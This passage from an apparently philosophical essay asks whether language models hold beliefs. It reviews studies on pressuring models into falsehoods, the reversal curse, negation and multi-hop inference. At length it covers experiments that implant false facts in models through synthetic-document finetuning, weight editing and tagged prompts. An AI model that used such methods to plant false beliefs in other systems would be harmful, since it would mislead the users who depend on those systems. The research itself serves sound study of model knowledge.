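Most of these studies used questions on which a reasonable person might have doubts. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, instead tested beliefs that hardly anyone would give up. They tried to get models to accept that the Earth is flat, that the Moon landing was fake, that evolution is false, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 5. They define a core belief as one on which many others depend. For example, someone who gave up 2 + 2 = 4 would have to rethink everything they knew about counting and measuring. The researchers expected a core belief to survive pressure or general scepticism if the conversation included no evidence against that particular claim.

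The test used four kinds of pressure. In some messages, the user appealed to a supposed friendship and asked the model to trust them over its training data. In others, the user argued that the model had no real knowledge because it only repeated patterns in its data. In a third kind, the user turned the model's earlier concessions against it, and in the fourth, the user criticised the model's way of arguing instead of the argument itself. A model counted as giving way if it either accepted the false claim or openly suspended judgement about the true one.

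Every model gave way in at least one line of conversation. The eight models from October 2025 typically gave way within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough. One DeepSeek model wrote that it was putting down its shield and then wrote that the Earth was flat. Some of the eight successors tested in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted these appeals and explained what was wrong with them. They gave way later, after they admitted that they could not prove their own reasoning was reliable and then let the user apply this admission to the claim itself.

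These results are weaker evidence than they first seem. Sokol and colleagues ran each conversation five times and recorded a model as giving way if it did so even once, so the results do not show how often models give way. They also treated "I suspend judgement" and "the Earth is flat" as the same outcome. They note that no model, when it gave way, kept the claim while conceding that it couldn't answer the argument, as they would expect a person to do. But their counting method guaranteed this result, because a model that kept the claim would not have counted as giving way. They also did not test any people, who may also give up a claim in conversation but continue to act on it. A philosophy student who has just read Descartes may well say that she cannot be certain that two and two make four, but still rely on arithmetic when she checks her change in a shop.

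The student's behaviour in the shop suggests a better test. If a model has really given up 2 + 2 = 4, it should go wrong when the user next asks it to add up a bill. One model did write a description of life on a flat Earth after accepting the claim, with a sun that circles overhead like a lamp. As Sokol and colleagues acknowledge, though, a model could write this while only supposing that the Earth is flat. A bill would be more revealing, because nothing in the request invites the model to keep up the supposition. (Researchers have also argued with models about false facts they had trained into them, which raises the same difficulty.)

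This test is also in tension with Gendler's requirement of immediate revision, because Sokol and colleagues look for beliefs so central that people protect them even when they lose the argument. A person can have both these core beliefs and ordinary ones that they revise immediately, so a model that protected none of the tested claims might lack core beliefs and still have ordinary ones. Sokol and colleagues conclude only that the five claims they tested did not behave as core beliefs.

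### Sixteen answers from one degree of belief

If a model has a belief, the same belief should show up in different things it does. Ben's words and actions conflicted when he said the bridge was closed but drove to it anyway. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for mismatches of this kind on a large scale. They started from the interpretationist idea that a system has the beliefs that best predict its behaviour, and asked whether a single number for degree of belief could predict everything a model said and chose in a given case.

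The researchers used three subjects. In one, a model read a patient's profile and considered whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In another, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and considered whether a certain player was one. In the third, it predicted which of two versions of a social science experiment would produce the higher average result. Each subject had 500 cases, and the researchers obtained 16 separate outputs for each case. Three were reports of how likely something was, including a plain numerical probability, and the other 13 were yes-or-no decisions.

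Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets. For example, a model might have to decide whether to:

- screen a patient if the chance of disease is at least one in three;
- take a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not;
- screen a patient when missing a case is twice as bad as screening somebody healthy.

All three decisions call for the same choice. If the probability of disease is p, the bet is worth 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is above zero only when p is more than a third. The third decision works out the same way.

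Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case had a hidden degree of belief, z, and that the chance of a "yes" rose with z. For each decision they fitted

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α + β ln(z/(1 − z))

where P is the probability of "yes" and β is positive. The numbers α and β fix how high z must be before "yes" becomes more likely than "no", and how sharp the change is. On new cases, they estimated z from the three reports alone and predicted the thirteen decisions, then did the reverse.

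For the strongest models, the predictions ranked pairs of outputs correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They remained accurate when the researchers fitted the equation on two subjects and tested it on the third, or left out one of the three ways of presenting a decision. Adding a second hidden number did not help. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

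Weaker models were much less consistent. Their decisions rose only loosely with z, and they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that wasn't worded as a bet. Smolin and Wilder think that even these models have something like degrees of belief, but don't follow the instructions for turning them into decisions. We would call this a framing effect in people, and we would not usually conclude that someone who dislikes betting has no opinion about the patient.

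The result for strong models is good evidence that their statements and choices come from the same assessment of a case. However, a very simple program could pass this test, as with the devaluation test. A spreadsheet that calculated the risk of kidney disease and compared it with each threshold would pass perfectly, though only on that subject. The models also had to give their reasoning first, so a model could have written down a probability and then applied it, much as the models in the coin experiment became consistent once they had written down the counts.

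Reasoning also led different runs of the same model to different degrees of belief. The researchers had two models reason about each case several times and asked for a probability after each attempt. About half of the variation between answers to the same case came from which reasoning the model had written. So it can matter whether we attribute a belief to the model or to one conversation. Also, z covers only what Li and colleagues call content. Two patients might both have a z of 0.3, one based on a full medical history and the other on almost nothing, and the experiment did not test whether new information would move the second estimate further.

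### Unbiased statements and biased choices

The cases most like Juliet's come from research on social bias. Bai and colleagues, in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), adapted the Implicit Association Test for eight models that companies had trained to avoid prejudice. They could not usefully time the models' responses, so they gave each model a list of pleasant and unpleasant words and asked it to put the name of one of two groups after each word. They also asked the models to choose between two people for a role, where the people's names suggested different groups. The models did well on direct questions about bias, but their associations and choices followed common stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

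In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues tested language models for racial bias without mentioning race. They gave the models text in African American English or standard American English and asked about the person who wrote it. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, and were more likely to convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. Yet when asked openly about African Americans, the same models gave mostly favourable descriptions. Training on human ratings tended to widen this gap between open statements and hidden bias. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, and it is unclear how far they show the same gap.

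The word-association result is the weaker of the two kinds of evidence. The human test requires quick responses, which makes it hard for people to give considered answers. A model that puts group names after words is under no such time pressure, and may be treating the task as a request for common associations. Anyone who knows the stereotypes could complete the list the same way without believing them. The choices between people are harder to explain this way, and the dialect results are harder still, because nothing in the prompt pointed to a stereotype.

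### Would such a bias be an alief?

The bias experiments give no reason to think that models have the feelings that are part of a typical alief. But Gendler allows for aliefs with no obvious feeling, and when a dialect prompts a harsher verdict regardless of the model's explicit statements about race, the dialect does look like a cue that triggers a response.

A model's unbiased statements might be more primitive than its bias, a possibility that hardly arises for Juliet. Developers train chatbots to give fair answers to questions about race, and a model could learn this as a narrow response to questions that mention race, while its choices still draw on associations from the rest of its training. Hofmann's finding that this kind of training widened the gap is consistent with this explanation. If the explanation is right, the fair answer is closer to Ben's habit of taking the old road, and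 the bias is better connected to everything else the model does.

Asking the model which of the two it believes would not help much. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which sound absurd even though they could be true. The models mostly recognised that such sentences were odd. But their judgements didn't match what the same models would say in the speaker's position, and their written reasoning often mentioned Moore's paradox, the philosophical puzzle about these sentences, by name. So a model's comments on the gap between its words and its beliefs may come from what it has read about such gaps.

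Evidence-sensitivity would not settle whether the bias is a belief either. If a model's biased choices stayed the same after it read good evidence against the stereotype, they would resemble the trembling of Gendler's visitor, but also Solomon's belief about women, which was stubborn and still a belief. Inferential promiscuity is also inconclusive, because although the bias affects decisions about jobs, verdicts and criminal sentences, a simple link between a dialect and unpleasant words could affect just as many.

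Form-sensitivity offers the clearest test, because rearranging the same words to change their meaning should change a belief but not an association. Researchers could invent a group, the Larians, and write two sets of texts with almost the same vocabulary, one saying that Larian drivers cause accidents and the other that they prevent them. After giving a model one of the sets, they would ask it about Larian drivers and have it choose between a Larian and somebody else to drive a school bus. If its statements followed the meaning of the texts but it chose against the Larian whichever set it had read, the state behind the choices would fail Madva's different-different condition, as people's automatic attitudes did in the alien experiment. If the choices also followed the meaning, it would be hard to call that state an alief, though it might still be something less than a belief. The researchers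 would need to put the texts into the model's training as well as its prompt, because its existing biases came from training.

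## Tests of inference and negation in language models

The Larian experiment would have to put the claim in a model's training data as well as in its prompt, because the same claim can have different effects depending on where the model got it. The source matters especially for inferential promiscuity. Suppose someone asks a model where Ada's husband was born. If the prompt states that Ada is married to Noor and that Noor was born in Lyon, the model can use both sentences. If it learned the two facts from separate training documents, it has to retrieve both from its weights. It also matters whether the model can write out its reasoning, because once it has written "Ada is married to Noor", that sentence is part of its context. A model that must answer immediately has to take both steps within its activations.

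### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found a simple inference that models could not make from facts they had learned in training. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", with thirty wordings of each. The name always came before the description for some celebrities and after it for others. When a question followed the trained order, the largest GPT-3 model gave the right description 50% of the time and the right name 96.7% of the time. When the question reversed the order, the model was almost never right. Given a description, it did not even rate the right name as more likely than a random one. Using larger models, adding paraphrases and including examples of other facts in both orders did not help.

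The researchers found a similar pattern with real celebrities. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given those parents' names, it identified only 33% of the children, even with ten attempts at each. This comparison is less controlled because the researchers did not know what was in GPT-4's training text. Training may also have taught GPT-4 to withhold information about private individuals, although models without that training were still much better at naming the parent than the child.

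The result looks like a failure of Madva's same-similar condition, which requires similar responses to the same thought in different words. "Daphne Barrington is the director of the film" and "The director of the film is Daphne Barrington" seem to express the same thought, but a model trained on one can answer questions that a model trained on the other cannot. The test works only if the description fits just one person. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". For example, Daphne could be a director without being the only one. The questions about parents also test something slightly different, the inference from "parent" to "child".

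However, Berglund and colleagues note that a model such as GPT-4 can reverse a statement that is in its prompt. A system that couldn't recognise the two sentences as equivalent would fail there too. The problem may therefore be retrieval, like failing to think of "deny" in Powers's spelling example. GPT-3 could often describe Daphne Barrington when a question contained her name, but it couldn't name her when asked about the film.

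*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) gives a mathematical explanation of the reversal curse. In a simplified model, one block of weights maps A to B and another maps B to A. Training on "A is B" fills in the first block but leaves the second at zero, so the right answer to a reversed question has no advantage over the wrong ones.

Developers can reduce the problem by changing the training data. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed but the names left intact. These models did far better on reversed questions. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), models reversed facts better when the facts were in the prompt than when the models had learned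 them by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning worked better when the training data also included inferences that the model had drawn in context.

But a model that answers in both directions may not have a single state behind both answers. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) reports that models trained to answer in both directions still seem to store the forward and reverse versions of a fact as separate entries. If so, correcting one might leave the other unchanged.

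### Joining two facts without writing

A model can sometimes answer a two-step question without combining the two facts involved. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born could guess the United States without knowing her birth year, if her name often appears near "United States" in the training text. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) therefore excludes questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

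Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided such shortcuts by inventing the facts. They made up 693 sets of three names: a person, that person's spouse and the city where the spouse was born. Four models, including GPT-4o, learned all the single facts through fine-tuning. For 450 of the sets, the training also included the two-step question of where the person's spouse was born, with its answer, to teach the models the task. When asked the same question about the other 243 sets, the models could usually answer if they wrote out the middle step, but did no better than chance if they didn't.

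The same research also found that models could combine two invented facts without writing out their reasoning if both facts had been in the same training document or were both in the prompt. They could often do the same with an invented fact and one they already knew. For instance, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language was Python, a model could often say who had created Kevin's favourite language.

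Where a model stores the facts doesn't seem to fully explain the failures. A model processes its layers in a fixed order, so it can't use the spouse's name to look up a birthplace stored in an earlier layer. But if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of the pairs of facts would be in a usable order, and the models should have answered about half of the questions. Balesni and colleagues also forced one model to store the facts in the right order, and it still failed.

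Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, give a better explanation, based on small networks that they trained from scratch on artificial facts. When a network learns a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only have to output it. In a two-step question, the upper layers would have to look up the second fact themselves. They learned to do this only for facts that had served as the second step of some question in training. The networks did much better when the researchers made the upper and lower layers share weights and ran the information through them twice, so that both steps could use the same weights.

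This explanation may also account for the Python example, since training data probably contains facts about Python in many combinations. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found a similar pattern in ordinary language. Their model could recall single facts with 97% accuracy but could answer new two-step questions only about individuals who had appeared in combined contexts during training. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), small models could extend two-step reasoning to new facts if the training data presented those facts in the position that the second step normally occupies. On this evidence, a trained fact is patchy in a sense close to Levy's, because it has only some of the inferential links that beliefs have, and which ones it has depends on how the training text was arranged.

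Most of these experiments used small networks or older models, and stronger models can take more steps without writing them down. *Think Fast* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 50% on chains of five and six steps. The models in *Physics of Language Models* (2026), which had 8 billion parameters, did poorly on two steps even when all the facts were in the prompt. The prompt gave three people's birth years and, for each of them, named another person born in the same year. The models had to give the birth year of one of those other people. Guessing would score 33%, and the best models scored only about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. However, a strong model's success on a long chain doesn't show that it can join facts it learned separately, unless the test also excludes shortcuts.

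It also seems unfair to disregard the inferences that models make in writing. Stich required beliefs to combine freely in inference, but he didn't require the inference to be silent. A model that writes down two trained facts and then draws the conclusion has used both. Stich's linguistics student couldn't do this with her stored rule of grammar, because she couldn't state it. Trained facts are therefore less isolated than subdoxastic states, even if they combine badly without writing. But this works only if the model writes down the relevant fact. If a question about errands doesn't lead the model to recall that a bridge is closed, its plan may still cross it.

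### Facts that no document states

A model can also learn a fact that no single training document contains. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) describes a test in which researchers fine-tune a model on many documents that depend on a hidden fact, then ask about that fact without putting any of the documents in the prompt. For example, the documents might give only the distances between an unnamed city and several known ones, and the researchers might then ask which city it is.

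*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites evidence that models can do this. It also describes experiments in which researchers trained models on claims from two kinds of source, along with other data that agreed with one kind and contradicted the other. The models learned more from the kind that the other data supported. Models can also draw conclusions about themselves. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions a model that stated its own code was insecure after researchers had fine-tuned it on examples of insecure code.

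Models can infer an unstated fact from many documents and yet fail to combine two stated ones. One possible reason is that representing the unstated fact improves the model's predictions on all the documents that depend on it, so training strengthens the representation. Connecting one person's marriage with another's birthplace doesn't improve predictions if the training text never connects them. If this is right, the model infers the unstated fact during training and only has to retrieve it when someone asks.

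### Negated and reworded statements

Tests of form-sensitivity usually put the statements in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to retrieve them. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) tested whether a model correctly changes its verdict when a single "not" is added to a statement. They took existing tests in which a model must say whether a statement contains a hallucination, meaning that it is false or conflicts with the information provided. They added "not" to each statement to reverse the correct verdict, and kept 1,950 pairs after checking.

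Four small models did much worse on the negated statements. Llama-3-8B, for example, judged 78% of the original dialogue statements correctly but only 45% of the negated ones. Three of the tests had 1,200 negated statements in total, half of them true. Mistral-7B correctly rejected 578 of the 600 false ones but accepted only 39 of the 600 true ones, so it seems to have treated "not" as a sign that a statement was false. Asking the models to reason in writing brought no consistent improvement, but the largest of them had only 8 billion parameters.

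Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, tested more recent models with questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" For ordinary questions that a model had answered correctly, they counted how often it gave the same answer to the negated version. GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer in 52% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 40%. Across all eight models, the rate ranged from 37% to 71%. When models changed their answer, they nearly always gave another answer of the right type, such as a different city.

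The more confident the models were of an answer, the more likely they were to repeat it when the question was negated. Someone who is sure that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easier to rule Madrid out when asked for a city that isn't the capital. The result makes more sense if "Spain" and "capital" make the model more likely to answer "Madrid", and the "not" has to counteract that effect. The models also tended to give the same replacement across questions, and they did worse when it was the answer they needed to avoid. For instance, a model that usually answers "Paris" when asked for a city that isn't a given country's capital would have more trouble when the country is France.

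*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written with "not" or with a prefix such as "un-". This is a clearer failure of same-similar than the reversal curse, because the whole statement is in the model's prompt. The paper also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun (2026) in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time when the prompt contained a simple negation, and 100% of the time when the negation was compound.

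Tests that use words such as "all" and "some" can similarly separate logic from association. If all X include Y and all Y include Z, then all X include Z, but a model might reach this conclusion just by linking X to Y and Y to Z. Replacing "all" with "some" leaves the links the same, but the conclusion no longer follows. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* suggests that such links may explain why fine-tuned models did better than chance on syllogisms. Models that had the premises in the prompt did much better than the fine-tuned models.

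### A test with four sentences

We can turn Madva's two conditions into a test. A model reads one of the following sentences about an invented person, Mara, and then answers "Did Mara hire Tom?" with "yes", "no" or "can't tell". The table compares a form-sensitive system with two others. One tracks only which words occur together, and the other also answers "no" whenever it sees "not".

| Sentence | Form-sensitive | Word co-occurrence only | Co-occurrence plus "not" |
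|---|---|---|---|
| Mara hired Tom. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| It was Mara, not Lena, who hired Tom. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mara did not hire Tom. | No | Yes | No |
| Tom hired Mara. | Can't tell | Yes | Yes |

Both crude systems get two answers out of four right, so a researcher should count how often a model gets all four right. With three possible answers to each question, random guessing would do this once in 81 sets on average. The second sentence also tells us something about Lena, so it isn't an exact rewording of the first, but it should lead to the same answer. For a strict test of same-similar, the researcher could add "It was Mara who hired Tom". She would also need to use many different names and verbs, so that the result doesn't depend on the model's existing associations with particular words.

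She could test "if" in the same way. Given "If Lena resigned, Mara hired Tom", the model should answer "can't tell". If she adds "Lena resigned", the answer should change to "yes". If she instead adds "Lena did not resign", it should remain "can't tell". A model that answered "no" in this last case would make the same mistake as the people who concluded that Ibbonif was not sincere, so this error alone would not be a good reason to deny that the model had beliefs.

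Researchers should also run the test on facts the model learned in training. They would fine-tune a separate copy of the model on each sentence, keep the sentences out of the prompt, and ask the same question with and without written reasoning. The reversal curse suggests that a model might pass when the sentence is in its prompt but fail when it learned the sentence in training. In that case, it would be misleading to say simply that the model is or isn't form-sensitive.

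### Inability and lapses

Madva's conditions allow for lapses, like Madeleine's slip when she was distracted, so a wrong answer doesn't necessarily show that a model lacks the ability. To check, a researcher can point out the error, phrase the question more naturally or let the model reason first. If the errors disappear across many new examples, they were probably lapses. But if a model succeeds only after reasoning in writing, the reasoning may have compensated for a state that is still insensitive to logical form. The same difficulty arose with people's automatic attitudes.

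Some of the failures that Yoon and colleagues found may be lapses or misunderstandings. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is a strange question, and a person might answer "Madrid" because she took the "not" for a misprint. Yoon and colleagues also trained one model to respond more strongly to negation, by amplifying the change that "not" already made to its answers. The share of answers that changed rose from 58% to 97% on the set of questions used for training, and from 47% to 85% on five other sets. Apparently the model already responded to "not", but often too weakly. Still, before this training it kept the familiar answer about half the time, and we would expect an attentive adult to do better.

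Older failures are weak evidence about current models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence* cites research from 2023 in which larger models handled negation no better than smaller ones, and sometimes worse. In the tests by Yoon and colleagues, however, the largest of three Gemma models repeated its original answer in 37% of cases and the smallest in 61%. We also can't infer from GPT-4's difficulty with questions about celebrities' parents in 2023 that a current model would have the same trouble, since developers may have changed the training data or added the facts in the missing direction. Only a new test with invented facts would show whether a current model can reverse a fact it learned in one direction.

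## Experiments that implant a false fact in a model

In the inference experiments, models learned facts about invented celebrities and married couples that did not contradict anything they had learned earlier. Researchers can also implant a fact that does. For example, most cake recipes call for an oven temperature of about 350°F (175°C), but researchers can train a model on text that gives 450°F (230°C) as the standard.

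An implanted fact makes a strong test because the researcher knows where it came from and can compare the model before and after. If the original model gives 350°F as the oven temperature for a cake and the altered one gives 450°F, the implanting must have caused the difference. The researcher can then ask about subjects less and less related to cakes and see where the effects stop. Imitation of human writers is also a weaker explanation for the altered model's answers than it usually is, since almost everything people have written about cakes supports the lower temperature.

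### Twenty-four facts and three ways to implant them

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this approach to measure "belief depth", the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one that a model learned in its original training. They checked whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether the fact survived challenges, and whether it looked like genuine knowledge in the model's activations. They chose 24 false facts in four classes, according to how strongly each conflicted with what the model already had in its weights:

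| Class | Example of a false fact | What it conflicts with |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025 | Nothing in the training text |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Reports of recent events |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
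| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science or history |

(A model's cutoff is the date at which its training text ends.) The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and implanted one fact at a time. Each fact came with several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, because a false fact raises further questions, such as whether a year would still be the same length if gravity weakened faster with distance.

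Slocum and colleagues compared three methods:

- Prompting. Another model wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's first message) to make the fact as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- Direct editing. An algorithm called AlphaEdit changed selected weights so that a phrase such as "the optimal temperature for cake baking" led to "450°F" instead of "350°F".
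- Synthetic-document training. A language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents that agreed with the false fact. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on these together with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

### The cake baked at 450°F

To see how widely the model applied the false fact about cakes, Slocum and colleagues gave it practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or making a web page with a recipe. They also tested an indirect implication by asking what safety rules a commercial bakery needs for high temperatures, without mentioning the baking temperature. A third kind of question asked for a rough estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Hotter ovens should wear out sooner, so a model that relied on the false fact should base its estimate on a shorter oven life.

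Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one. Prompting and document training both got the model to use most of the facts in all these ways, although the egregious ones had less effect on practical tasks. The fact about gravity even affected estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Models trained only on English documents gave the same kind of answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Direct editing mostly failed. It often implanted one aspect of a fact without the rest, and the result was more like Stich's isolated rule of grammar.

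Using a fact about cakes to work out a maintenance budget is close to inferential promiscuity. But 40,000 documents about very hot ovens may state some of the consequences being tested. A model that has read about burns in bakeries that bake at 450°F can recommend thicker gloves without inferring anything. When the researchers trained on paraphrases of one description instead of varied documents, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. They think varied documents make a model connect the fact with its other knowledge, but varied documents are also more likely to include something close to the test question.

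Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, give some support to this less flattering explanation. They report from their work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that models often recalled an implanted fact when asked but ignored it in a later task. For example, documents saying that European regulators prefer cautious programming might not affect how a model rewrote a TypeScript program. In some experiments, recall improved greatly when the documents were closer to the task, for instance when they linked the regulations to TypeScript. These are practitioners' notes, not a controlled study, but they fit the earlier finding that a trained fact's inferential links depend on how the training text presents it. A cleaner test would remove every document that mentioned wear on ovens and then ask for the maintenance budget.

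A model can also bring up an implanted fact too often. In one of Slocum and colleagues' examples, a model trained on a false fact about Relyvrio, a drug for motor neurone disease, mentioned the drug when a user wanted advice on a career in healthcare policy. The researchers reduced this effect by mixing web pages with the synthetic documents and by starting every synthetic document with a fixed tag, so that the model learned to raise the subject mainly after the tag. Højmark and Scheurer dropped the tag, and sometimes the web pages too, to make their models use the facts more. But a fact that comes up everywhere is not better integrated than one that comes up when it matters, because a model can mention a fact often without drawing conclusions from it.

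### Does holding on count for or against belief?

Prompted and document-trained models responded differently when the researchers challenged them. One implanted fact was that Kansas voters had approved a constitutional amendment in 2022 that removed abortion protections, by 52% to 48%, when in fact they rejected it. The researchers told the model that it had just been "finetuned on something false" and should answer from common sense. In the transcripts, the prompted model then gave the true result, while the document-trained model repeated the false one. Document-trained models also mostly kept their implanted facts through four rounds of debate with a second model, and when they had to find the error in a text that stated the fact, though they were less likely to keep egregiously false ones.

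Longer reasoning made almost no difference. The researchers implanted six false facts in Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason in writing, and varied the length of its reasoning up to about 1,200 tokens. The model switched between the implanted fact and the true one partway through its reasoning at most 10% of the time. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was the usual advice for cakes but still concluded with 450°F.

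Slocum and colleagues treat this robustness as a sign of belief depth, but by the standard of evidence-sensitivity it might count against belief. A state that survives good arguments against it is stable but unresponsive to evidence, like Solomon's opinion about women. In the Kansas debate, however, the second model argued that so narrow a vote could hardly have had immediate legal effects, which is a poor reason to doubt the result. A sensible person would not have given way either. The document-trained models look worse in another test, where the researchers pointed out known facts that contradicted the implanted one. The models often replied that the matter required a "nuanced understanding" and kept both the implanted fact and the known ones.

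Strong evidence did make the model agree with the implanted fact much less often. The researchers made it appear that the model had searched the web and found a full account of the truth. However, when they gave the original model a search result that supported the falsehood, its answers moved towards the falsehood by a comparable amount. An implanted fact therefore seems about as easy to dislodge as a genuine one, which supports the claim that the two are alike. The results also suggest that the models respond to whatever looks authoritative in the context, whether or not it is true.

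### Learning from documents marked as false

If a state is a belief, evidence should also affect how it forms, and the results on this are mixed. Training needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to have much effect, and egregious facts benefited from more documents. The probability that the original model assigned to a false answer predicted fairly well how deeply training would implant it (r² was near 0.6 on most measures), much as a careful reader would need more evidence for a less plausible claim. But it made no difference whether the documents cited well-known institutions, fictional ones or none at all.

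In a more extreme version, the researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. Some notices also identified the false parts. The notices made the egregious facts take hold less firmly but had little or no effect on the others. The model could easily recognise the documents as false when asked, but apparently did not use this ability during training. This result resembles Deutsch and Strack's prediction that a denial can strengthen the association it denies. It also resembles Mandelbaum and Quilty-Dunn's theory that people automatically believe what they take in, so the model's response may be more like human belief than it seems.

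The same experiments help test whether the model is only playing along. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on conversations that included an instruction to pretend the false facts were true. When they removed the instruction, the model no longer answered as if the facts were true. They also told a model that had not been trained on the false facts to pretend, then put it in situations where a false answer would cause harm. It gave up the subtle and before-cutoff facts much more often than the document-trained models did. So document training produces something other than a readiness to pretend on request, although that could still be a more persistent kind of role-play.

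### Gravity that is both inverse-cube and not

Researchers trained a model on a false law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to 1/r³ instead of 1/r², where r is the distance between them. Under the false law, doubling the distance cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter. The model used this law to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it correctly identified the law as the error.

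The request gave the model a hint by implying that the text contained a mistake. The hint cannot be the whole explanation, because the same request did not lead the Kansas model to find the real error. The gravity model must still have had access to the inverse-square law, or to enough other physics to see that the inverse-cube law was wrong.

People can be fragmented in a similar way, as Lewis was about the street and the railway in his town. A physics student might copy a wrong formula from her notes all afternoon, then immediately spot the same mistake in a friend's homework. In Frankish's terms, the model relies on the false law by default and on the true one when it reflects. Marley-Payne could say that the model believes each law relative to a different task.

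The labels matter less than what happens when the two sides meet. The student would correct her own work. The model partly passes this test, because asking it to criticise its answer and then answer again greatly reduced its use of egregious false facts. But the correction lasts only for that conversation, and the model would presumably use the inverse-cube law again in a new one. Human fragmentation can also return after someone has noticed it, as Ben's did on the second morning, but people usually learn something from the first correction.

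### Making a model believe whatever is in its prompt

When a false fact was given only in the prompt, the model used it widely but gave it up when challenged. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to implant false facts through a prompt as deeply as training on documents does. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on synthetic documents about many different false facts, with each document preceded by its fact inside a special tag. This was meant to teach the model to treat anything in the tag as something it already knew. They then put a new false fact in the tag and tested the model on it.

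The main measure, the "belief rate", is the share of answers that use the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, it rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. In one transcript, the tag contained the claim that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. When asked how old the company was, the model wrote that it remembered the founding date, assumed the current year was 2023 and answered 28.

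The effect was weaker under repeated challenge. The user asked whether the model was sure, then claimed to have found authoritative references that contradicted the false fact. The trained model asserted the false fact throughout in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the original model. Further training, which rewarded the model for acting on the fact without naming the prompt, raised this to 55%. Models trained on documents about a single fact kept asserting it more often than this model did before or after the further training.

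The belief rate is an imperfect measure of belief because it counts an answer as a failure if the model names its source. Someone who says she read in the paper that a bridge is closed still believes that it is closed. As Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge, the further training could also have taught the model only to hide the source. With a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, about 90% of answers followed the fact, but no more than 20% did so without mentioning the prompt. The larger model may have been following an instruction, or it may only have been more open about where the fact came from.

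The study also found a side effect that complicates the tests of generality. The researchers asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as a mineral called orrenite and the Ondari River. On average, the original model gave the invented things a 0.8% chance of being real, while models trained on documents about just one false fact gave them 34%. Nothing about cakes or Kansas implies that the Ondari River exists, so this change can't be an inference from the implanted fact. When an implanted fact seems to have affected a distant subject, researchers therefore need to check that the effect follows from the fact's content.

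### Models, judges and the choice of facts

Slocum and colleagues developed their method on Llama 3.3 70B, and by their measures it worked best on that model. They repeated some tests with six facts on other models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally took up the facts at least as well as the smaller ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also took them up strongly. But all these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at detecting when something they learned conflicts with the rest of what they learned.

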